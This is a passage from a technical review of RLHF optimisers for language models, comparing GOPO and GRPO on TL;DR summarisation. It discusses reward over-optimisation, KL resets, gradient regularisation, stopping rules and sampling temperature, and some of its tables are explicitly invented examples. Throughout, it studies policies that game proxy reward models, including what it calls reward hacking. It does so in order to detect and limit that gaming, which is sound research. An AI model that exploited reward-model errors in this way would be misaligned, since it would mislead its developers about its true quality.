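The first two columns are averages over checkpoints at a decoding temperature of 0.5. Most of GOPO's lead disappears in the last column. The three results there average 0.51, and if each used about 200 posts, the standard error of that average would be about 0.02. The data are therefore consistent with a tie or a small advantage for GOPO at equal KL, but probably not with the full 7-point lead at 8B.

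The 4B lead shrinks during training, as it does in the invented example. The drop at this temperature is about 3 points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors, estimated from the scatter between checkpoints. The drop is similar or larger at the other two decoding temperatures (0.56 to 0.52 and 0.55 to 0.50). This makes noise in the judging a less likely explanation, although all three temperatures test the same pair of training runs.

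GOPO's lead at 4B may have shrunk because GRPO caught up as both policies approached the same level, not because GOPO's summaries got worse. The estimates in the earlier section showed no decline in either 4B policy. The steady leads at 8B and 1.7B could still come from a difference in learning speed alone. If quality rose with the logarithm of the number of steps, an algorithm that learnt twice as fast would keep the same lead throughout.

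Comparing algorithms at equal KL is a useful control, but it shouldn't be the only comparison, since harmless changes in wording also increase KL. A fair report gives win rates at equal steps and at equal KL, and then compares each algorithm's best checkpoint.

### A measured peak outside summarisation

The GOPO runs have no independent score to show whether they went past their peak. Yang, Guo and colleagues report such a score over the course of training in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), but for a different task. They trained Qwen3 policies with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM judge marks as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

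The training judge was GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, the team also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so using it for every training answer would have been too expensive.

For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's gold score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72% by step 600. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The science policy peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had lost about 21 points by step 600.

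Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in a judge would shift its whole curve, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. The curves could move in opposite directions if the bias grew with some feature of the answers. By late training, every answer from the science policy ran to the length limit, so the stronger judge may have been marking answers down for being cut off. Cut-off answers would still be a fault in the policy, and a plot of average length would have revealed it without a judge.

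Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all answers to a question. No criterion then earns reward every time, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on a template that satisfies it.

| 8B policy | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
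| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changes the peaks and mainly slows the decline after them. The ordinary policy scores higher at its peak than either dropout policy late in training, so a team that can get periodic gold scores would gain more from stopping near the peak than from using dropout. The peak values are slightly too high because each is the best of about 30 checkpoints, but on science this bias is far too small to explain the difference.

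These two tasks peaked at different steps, so step 240 is not a general limit. Choi and colleagues used the same model family and learning rate, and their 8B runs ended at step 200. If training on TL;DR followed a similar course, their runs would have stopped before any clear decline.

### The KL penalty and reference resets

The KL penalty is the standard way to limit how far the policy moves during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. A fixed penalty can also prevent further useful learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of long training on reasoning tasks, reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that updates change the policy less and less.

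*Scaling Up RL* solves this with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the penalty with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimiser's running averages. The penalty drops to zero, so the policy can move again. The paper keeps the penalty between resets because it makes training steadier and keeps the policy's output varied.

In theory, a reset only weakens the penalty. As with GVPO's moving reference, k fully converged stages with weight β give the same result as one with weight β/k, so choosing the number of resets is also deciding how long to train.

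Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on TL;DR and found a benefit that this theory doesn't explain. Their gold model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries from the starting model. They trained a proxy on those labels and optimised policies against it with Dr. GRPO, which they call GRPO. Resets normally came every 200 steps. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference summaries, as judged by the gold model.

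| Policy | Starting model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets add about 16 points for the two smallest policies, 8 for Pythia 2.8B, and nothing for Qwen 1.5B. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. With resets, the 1B Pythia policy beats the 2.8B one, which suggests that differences of a few points may not be reliable.

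The team also checked whether a weaker penalty was enough. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in stage i helped, but less than the resets did. At step 1,200, a run with resets and a run with a weaker fixed penalty had similar proxy scores, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold score.

In runs of 1,500 steps, resetting every 400 steps gave an even better trade-off between gold score and KL than resetting more often, but the team considered this too expensive. Resetting as soon as the reward stops rising may therefore lose some of the benefit. Anyone using resets should also log KL from the original starting model, because KL from the current reference returns to zero at every reset.

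### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets work because they lead the policy to flatter regions, where a small change in its parameters hardly changes the average reward. They connect flatness to the accuracy of the reward model in three steps:

1. A penalty on the size of the gradient steers training towards flat regions.
2. In a flat region, the policy rarely produces two similar answers with very different scores.
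3. If similar answers really are similar in quality, a large score gap between them must be partly an error by the reward model.

The last step has a formula. Call two answers close if they are within distance δ, and suppose their true rewards can then differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two sampled answers are close but have proxy scores more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

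2[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × P.

With K = 3, a true gap of at most 0.5, and 10% of pairs affected, the excess is at least 0.022.

The ideal objective would subtract the reward model's current loss from the expected reward, but measuring that loss requires fresh preference labels. Gradient regularisation uses the squared length of the gradient instead:

maximise J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength. An exact gradient of the second term would need second derivatives, so the code estimates it from two ordinary gradients of the training loss:

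1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters temporarily by ε × g₁, with ε = 0.001, and compute a second gradient, g₂, using the same summaries.
3. Restore the parameters and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The code minimises a loss, so the temporary move goes in the direction that lowers the reward. Take a single parameter with g₁ = −1.00 and γ = 0.01. If the climb is getting steeper, the slope just behind the policy is gentler, say g₂ = −0.95. The combined gradient is then −1.00 + 0.01 × 0.05/0.001 = −0.50, and the step is half as long. If the climb is levelling off and g₂ = −1.05, the combined gradient is −1.50 and the step is half as long again. Training therefore slows down where the reward is rising ever more steeply. (The paper's printed update equation uses γ/2 where its code uses γ, so anyone copying a value should check which version it belongs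 to.)

The extra gradient adds little to the total training time when generation takes most of it. In one mathematics experiment, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the extra gradient increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. The relative increase in total time would be larger for short summaries.

The evidence for the explicit version on TL;DR summaries is weak. It comes from checks on implementation details, with Pythia 1B and one training run per setting. Win rates were 48.7%, 58.4%, 55.5% and 47.6% as γ rose from 0.0003 to 0.01. The best of these is below the 62.2% for ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty, and far below the 78.1% with resets. In a separate test with Qwen 0.5B, strong regularisation reduced the proxy's loss on the policy's own summaries to below its initial value, which neither the KL penalty nor resets achieved. The explicit version may therefore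 keep the reward model accurate on TL;DR without producing the best summaries.

Gradient regularisation's wins over the KL penalty come from other tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it reached 59.2% with a 3-billion-parameter policy, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty and 49.2% for resets. In three runs of the whole pipeline at 1.5 billion parameters, it beat the KL penalty each time, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points, but resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model. On school mathematics graded by a small LLM judge, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularisation, but rose to 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

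**Limits of the argument.** The proof assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed variation, whereas text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. On TL;DR, for example, a reward model might plausibly give a small bonus to every longer summary. That error is smooth and widespread, so flattening the reward wouldn't remove it.

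The evidence that gradient size tracks accuracy is a correlation within one kind of run. With Pythia 1B on TL;DR, the gradient norm jumped after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward settled, the norm fell, as did the sharpness of the region and the reward model's loss on the policy's summaries.

GOPO's advantages make the random part of the gradient about 1.31 times as long as GRPO's in groups of eight. If larger gradients go with a less accurate reward model, GOPO might exploit Skywork's errors sooner, but nobody seems to have tested this. Comparing the two logged gradient norms wouldn't be enough, because multiplying the advantages by a constant lengthens the gradient without making the reward steeper. GOPO's and GRPO's advantages also stay large when the scores in a group are nearly equal, whereas they shrink in the Dr. GRPO version that Ackermann and colleagues used.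 A proper test would take GOPO and GRPO policies at equal KL, compute both gradients with the same advantage formula, and use a gold model to check how accurately Skywork ranks each policy's summaries.

### Stopping on an independent score

None of these methods guarantees that quality will keep rising, so a run still needs a stopping rule. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple one for computing platforms that train many models at once. The platform ends a run after two consecutive falls in an evaluation score that the policy doesn't train on, and keeps the best checkpoint.

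The rule was tested only in simulation. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it kept rising. The rule detected 99.3% of the runs that declined and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point wrongly ended 64.5% of the healthy runs.

Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%. When the rule required four consecutive falls, it almost never triggered. This is largely a result of the set-up, because with an evaluation every 15% of the run, few remain after the peak.

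Two falls in a row are weak evidence of a real decline when the score is as noisy as a typical win rate. If true quality is constant and the errors are independent, three successive scores will fall twice in a row one time in six. Over ten evaluations, the chance of this happening at least once is 77%. Stopping while quality is flat does little harm, but the rule can also end a run that is still improving. If the true win rate rises by 1 point per evaluation and each evaluation uses 500 different posts, any three successive scores still have about a 7% chance of falling twice.

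An over-optimisation detector that needs no judge can help decide when to run evaluations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used one, called MOP, to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy on general instructions and dialogue. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting policy did better than one trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty. Because such a detector doesn't measure quality directly, an alarm is a better reason to run an extra evaluation than to stop training.

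For TL;DR, the following procedure allows for the noise:

1. Before training, choose a scorer that played no part in the reward, a fixed opponent such as the human-written summaries, and 500 posts for evaluation. Set aside another 500 for the final test.
2. Set a maximum number of steps and a maximum KL from the starting model, in case the score never falls.
3. Save checkpoints at roughly equal intervals in the square root of KL, for example at 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats. Record the step, the average length and the validation reward for each.
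4. Measure every checkpoint's win rate on the same evaluation posts, showing the judge each pair in both orders.
5. Stop when two consecutive checkpoints are below the best one by more than the margin of error for a comparison on the same posts (about 4.4 points in the earlier example with 500 posts).
6. Keep the best checkpoint, or an earlier one that is within the margin and has drifted less. Test it again on the posts set aside, preferably with some human judgements.

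Here is an invented run:

| KL (nats) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The EvalStop rule would end this run at 36 nats, after two falls. The rule with a margin does not count the fall to 0.61, so it would end the run at 49 nats. Both rules would keep the checkpoint at 16 nats, although the one at 9 nats is only 1 point lower and might do as well on new posts.

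To compare GOPO with GRPO, a team would apply the procedure separately to each run, with the same opponent, posts and limits. GRPO could then train past the step where GOPO stopped. The judge would compare the two chosen policies directly on the held-out posts, and the team would report each policy's step count and KL.

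## Setting the sampling temperature

Every win rate and KL value in a comparison of policy optimisers depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a language model picks less likely tokens. A team sets a rollout temperature for the summaries the policy writes during training and a decoding temperature for those it writes in testing or use. The rollout temperature affects what the policy learns, while the decoding temperature affects only which summaries the trained policy produces.

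### The formula

At each position in a summary, the model gives every possible token i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit. With temperature T, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ/T)).

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token A (2) | Token B (1) | Token C (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
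| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.696 | 0.229 | 0.075 |
| 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

These differences build up over a whole summary. If a 40-token summary offered the same three choices at every position, C would appear at least once in 47% of summaries at temperature 0.5 and 96% at 0.9, but almost never at 0.1. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding).

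Many systems add top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. With p = 0.95, C can't appear at a temperature of 0.5, because A and B together have 98% of the probability. At a temperature of 0.9 they have 92%, so C can still appear. A paper that reports the temperature but not top-p therefore leaves out part of the sampling setting.

Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every gap between logits, and training can widen those gaps too. If training doubles them, the new policy gives the same probabilities at temperature 1.0 as the old policy did at 0.5. Two policies sampled at the same temperature may therefore differ a good deal in how varied their summaries are.

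### What a group of rollouts can teach

GRPO and GOPO learn from differences between summaries of the same post, and a very low rollout temperature leaves hardly any. Both methods' advantages sum to zero within a group, so if all eight summaries were identical, their contributions to the policy update would cancel, whatever their advantages. If the summaries are nearly identical, most of the update still cancels, and dividing by the standard deviation can't restore it. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) cites experiments by Razin and colleagues in which GRPO trained more slowly when the starting model's answers varied less in reward.

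People also rank near-identical summaries unreliably. In OpenAI's 2020 project, the hardest pairs researchers judged were high-temperature samples from a single policy, and they agreed on these only about 65% of the time. Low-temperature samples are more alike, so they are presumably even harder to rank.

A high rollout temperature causes a different problem by making some summaries garbled. Suppose seven decent summaries score from 1.2 down to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, and a garbled one scores −8. GRPO gives the garbled summary an advantage of −2.64 and the other seven advantages from 0.48 down to 0.28, which leaves little difference between the best and the seventh best. GOPO gives the best an advantage of 2 and the seventh best −1.43. GOPO's lead over GRPO might therefore grow with the rollout temperature, though Choi and colleagues don't say so.

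Rollout temperature also affects which reward model errors the policy finds. In the three-output example from Gans, the worst output has the highest reward and a starting probability of 2%. Treat each output as a single token, and suppose that every post in a training step of 1,024 samples offers the same three choices:

| Rollout temperature | Probability of the overrated output | Expected number per step |
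|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.020 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.034 | 34 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 delays the discovery of this error but doesn't prevent it. Once the output is sampled and receives its high score, the update makes it more probable. The same table would apply to a rare output that really was better, so a lower temperature also delays useful discoveries.

### Temperature inside the update

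*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that rollouts sampled at any temperature other than 1 don't follow the policy's own distribution. If the training code calculates probabilities from the original logits, those probabilities won't match the distribution the samples came from.

This can also distort the logged KL. In the three-summary example from the first section, the policy writes summary A 80% of the time and the true KL is 0.20 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would produce A 96% of the time, and the average log-ratio of the samples would be 0.42 nats, about twice the true KL. A run that stops at a fixed KL could therefore stop too early.

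The code can avoid the mismatch by dividing the logits by the sampling temperature when it calculates probabilities for the update. Training then optimises the policy as sampled at that temperature, so decoding at another temperature uses a distribution that the training didn't optimise directly.

### Rollout experiments

In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared several rollout temperatures on mathematics tasks, training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a leave-one-out baseline like RLOO's. They report that training at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. The table gives accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, with top-p at 0.95 throughout.

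| Rollout temperature | MATH500 | AIME | Omni-MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 10.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.9 | 78.2 | 19.1 | 32.0 |
| 1.1 | 84.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| 1.2 | 86.4 | 29.3 | 38.6 |
| 1.3 | 84.6 | 24.3 | 36.4 |

Hou and colleagues suggest that a policy which starts to repeat itself or write nonsense at a low temperature rarely samples a coherent answer, so it cannot learn to recover. In a further run at a temperature of 1.2, they excluded tokens that were very improbable compared with the most likely one (a method called min-p), and accuracy fell to 78.8, 11.5 and 31.6. The excluded tokens therefore seem to have been useful, which fits the explanation, but the explanation is still a conjecture.

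*Scaling Up RL* also found training more stable at a temperature of 1.2 than at lower temperatures, and warns that low temperatures can limit exploration, especially early in training. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) trained policies with GRPO at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, then calculated the temperature at which each answer would have been most probable. Answers with positive advantages and answers with negative advantages clustered around different temperatures. A reward can therefore favour a certain degree of randomness as well as certain content, and the policy may learn to sharpen or flatten its distribution.

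These findings don't justify a rollout temperature of 1.2 for summaries. When a program checks mathematics answers, a rare answer that earns the reward has at least reached the right result, so wide exploration is fairly safe. With a learned reward model, a rare summary may score highly only because the model overrates it.

No published experiment seems to have varied the rollout temperature in reinforcement learning on TL;DR against a learned reward model, or measured its effect on over-optimisation with an independent scorer. The nearest experiment is in *InCo-DPO* (2025), which varied the temperature used to generate answers for preference training. Temperature hardly changed the average reward, but at low settings the answers were so alike that the reward gap between them was small and the policy learnt too little. At high settings the answers fitted the current policy less well, and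 results got worse again. The method starts some answers with a few tokens from a stronger model and trains on pairs, so its results are only a rough guide to GRPO or GOPO.

### Decoding temperature and summary quality

In their 2020 TL;DR experiments, Stiennon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 when they wanted several different summaries to choose from. For single summaries, they tested a range of temperature and top-p settings, and very low temperatures did better than either moderate ones or top-p sampling. The best temperature can depend on the model. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) found that labellers preferred a 6-billion-parameter supervised model at about 0.6 and a 175-billion-parameter one at about 0.3. Comparing two models at the same temperature can therefore favour one of them.

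*Direct Preference Optimization* compared policies with the human-written TL;DR summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1, using GPT-4 as the judge. DPO won about 61% of the time at temperature 0. PPO also did best at 0, winning 57% of the time, but its win rate fell as the temperature rose. At high temperatures it could do no better than the base model, GPT-J, which had no summarisation training.

Sampling at a higher temperature can reduce summary quality by far more than the difference between algorithms. In the human evaluation described earlier, the PPO policy at temperature 1.0 won only 17% of comparisons with the same policy at temperature 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that result implies a score gap about five times as large as the one implied by DPO's 58% win rate against PPO.

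In the same paper's dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate stayed fairly stable during training at several decoding temperatures. The paper presents the slight decrease as possible over-optimisation. The experiment is unusual in varying both training length and decoding temperature, but DPO has no rollouts during training, so the experiment can't show the effect of rollout temperature.

Xu and colleagues seem to contradict the PPO result. In their TL;DR comparisons at temperatures of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.25, DPO improved as the temperature fell, but PPO got worse. They suggest that PPO did worse because it was trained at 1.0. But they compared the algorithms with one another at each temperature, so PPO's win rate against DPO would fall at 0.25 if DPO's summaries improved and PPO's stayed the same. The earlier experiment used human-written summaries as a fixed baseline, so its curves are better evidence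 of how each policy responds to temperature.

An algorithm's lead can also change with decoding temperature. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared a modified version of PPO, called VR-PPO, with the ordinary version:

| Decoding temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR-PPO's win rate against PPO | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

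A test with greedy decoding alone would have shown no benefit from the modification. The win rate in the paper's comparison of GRPO with VR-GRPO changed even more, from 0.52 at temperature 0.25 to 0.77 at temperature 0.75, but it is unclear which algorithm's win rate this is because the caption and the row label name the two in opposite orders.

### GOPO's lead at three decoding temperatures

Choi and colleagues had GPT-5 compare outputs from GOPO and GRPO at decoding temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows GOPO's TL;DR win rates, averaged over all checkpoints.

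| Policy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1.7B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

GOPO's average lead hardly changes with temperature. Judging by the scatter between checkpoints, two averages in the same row would have to differ by about 3 points to be distinguishable from noise, and no pair does. Individual checkpoints are less consistent. At a temperature of 0.9, for example, the 4B GOPO policy's last three win rates are 0.48, 0.49 and 0.49. On UltraChat, the chat dataset, GOPO's average is 1 to 2 points lower at 0.9 than at 0.1 for all three model sizes.

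Choi and colleagues describe this as robustness across sampling temperatures. That is a fair description of GOPO's average lead on TL;DR, but it doesn't show that over-optimisation is independent of temperature. Suppose GOPO beats the human-written summaries 65% of the time at temperature 0.1 and 50% at 0.9, while GRPO beats them 58% and 43% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GOPO would beat GRPO about 57% of the time at both temperatures, even though both policies' win rates against the human-written summaries fell by 15 percentage points.

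The example from Gans shows how decoding temperature could hide or exaggerate over-optimisation. It again treats each output as a single token, and a smaller penalty weight λ means stronger optimisation. The table gives the mean true acceptability of the same trained policies at three decoding temperatures.

| λ | Decoding at 1.0 | Decoding at 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
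| 0.035 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

At λ = 0.01, the policy produces the overrated output 23% of the time at temperature 1.0, and quality is well past its peak. Greedy decoding shows no decline because the best output is still the most probable. Near λ = 0.006, the overrated output becomes the most probable, and greedy quality drops abruptly from 0.90 to 0.40. The change would be less abrupt in a real summary, which has many tokens, but a team that tests only at low temperatures could still miss the early decline.

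The GOPO tables also don't show the effect of rollout temperature, since all the decoding tests use policies from the same training runs. The tests always decoded both policies at the same temperature, which may have suited one better than the other. The human evaluation in the DPO paper instead used the best temperature for each policy, 0.25 for DPO and 0 for PPO.

### When training and test sampling differ

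A policy can also do well on the samples it generates in training and badly when people use it. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) report such a gap in an appendix to *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with GRPO for 240 steps, with eight answers per problem and a rollout temperature of 1.0. They tested it both on one processor and split across two. Splitting the model slightly changes the rounding in its calculations.

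| Step | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 76.4 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Test accuracy, one processor | 73.2 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 58.4 |
| Test accuracy, two processors | 74.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

Test accuracy fell from about 75% to 58.4% in the last 40 steps, while training accuracy stayed near 77%. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking. They attribute it to the policy adapting to the reward as it appeared in training samples, in a way that did not carry over to the test distribution.

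Their temperature sweep on MATH500 offers some support:

| Model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 52.4 | 46.8 | 32.8 | 0.4 |
| 7B, GRPO with 8 answers per problem | 66.8 | 68.4 | 73.8 | 0.4 |
| 7B, GRPO with 16 answers per problem | 73.0 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 10.6 |
| 32B, GRPO with 8 answers per problem | 81.6 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 25.2 |

Before training, the 7B model did better at a sampling temperature of 0.1 than at 1.0. After GRPO with eight answers per problem, it did best at 1.0, the rollout temperature, which would be expected if training had fitted the policy to that setting. This didn't hold for the other two GRPO policies, which did best at 0.6.

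The sudden fall at step 240 has other possible causes. By then the policy had seen each of its roughly 8,500 training problems about 15 times, so it may have overfitted to them. The 8-point gap between running on one processor and on two suggests that its answers had also become sensitive to tiny numerical changes. The appendix gives no decoding temperature for these tests, so a temperature mismatch is hard to confirm. The reward came from checked answers, so the cause can't be a learned reward model overrating bad text.

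In a longer run of 1,000 steps, GRPO's accuracy first fell clearly after step 400 at high decoding temperatures, then at all temperatures. In the example from Gans, the problem also appears at temperature 1.0 before it appears in greedy decoding. A few tests at a high temperature might therefore give an early warning on TL;DR too. They should include the starting model at the same temperature, because very high temperatures can ruin a healthy model's output. Even before training, the 7B model above was right only 0.4% of the time at 1.5.

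### An experiment that would separate the effects

Distinguishing the effects of temperature in training from those at test time requires varying the two settings independently and scoring the results with a gold model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) measured gold reward at decoding temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, but did not vary the rollout temperature. All its models scored highest at 0.7 and considerably lower at the other three, while the gains of its training methods over the baselines stayed fairly stable.

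For TL;DR, a full version could run as follows:

1. Label summary pairs with a gold reward model and train a smaller proxy on the labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger so that the proxy can't capture its preferences completely, just as a real reward model can't capture people's.
2. Train GOPO and GRPO policies against the proxy at rollout temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2, with three random seeds each. Keep top-p the same in every run and use the rollout temperature when calculating the probabilities for the update.
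3. Save ten checkpoints from each run, spaced by KL from the starting model. Measure that KL on separate samples at temperature 1.0, so that it means the same thing in every run.
4. Decode each checkpoint, and the starting model, at 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2 on the same 500 posts. Record the proxy score, the gold score and the average length.

Training would use most of the compute. Eighteen runs of 200 steps, with 1,024 summaries per step, would generate about 3.7 million summaries. Decoding every checkpoint at four temperatures would add 360,000, or about 10%.

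The results need reading together, as these invented gold scores show:

| Rollout temperature | Decoding at 0.7 | Decoding at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Raising the decoding temperature lowers the score by 0.9 points after training at temperature 0.7, but by only 0.1 after training at 1.2. Most of the larger drop therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test sampling. If both drops had been 0.9 points, the cause would more likely be decoding itself, and the starting model would probably show a similar drop.

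Measuring over-optimisation requires evaluating the whole series of checkpoints. If the gold score peaked at a lower KL in the runs with hotter rollouts, whatever the decoding temperature, hotter sampling would have helped the policy find the proxy's errors sooner. If the peak moved only with the decoding temperature, the training would be the same and only its effects on the decoded summaries would differ. Comparing GOPO's and GRPO's curves at each rollout temperature would also show whether using ranks helps more when the groups contain garbled summaries, and whether it hurts when the summaries are nearly alike.
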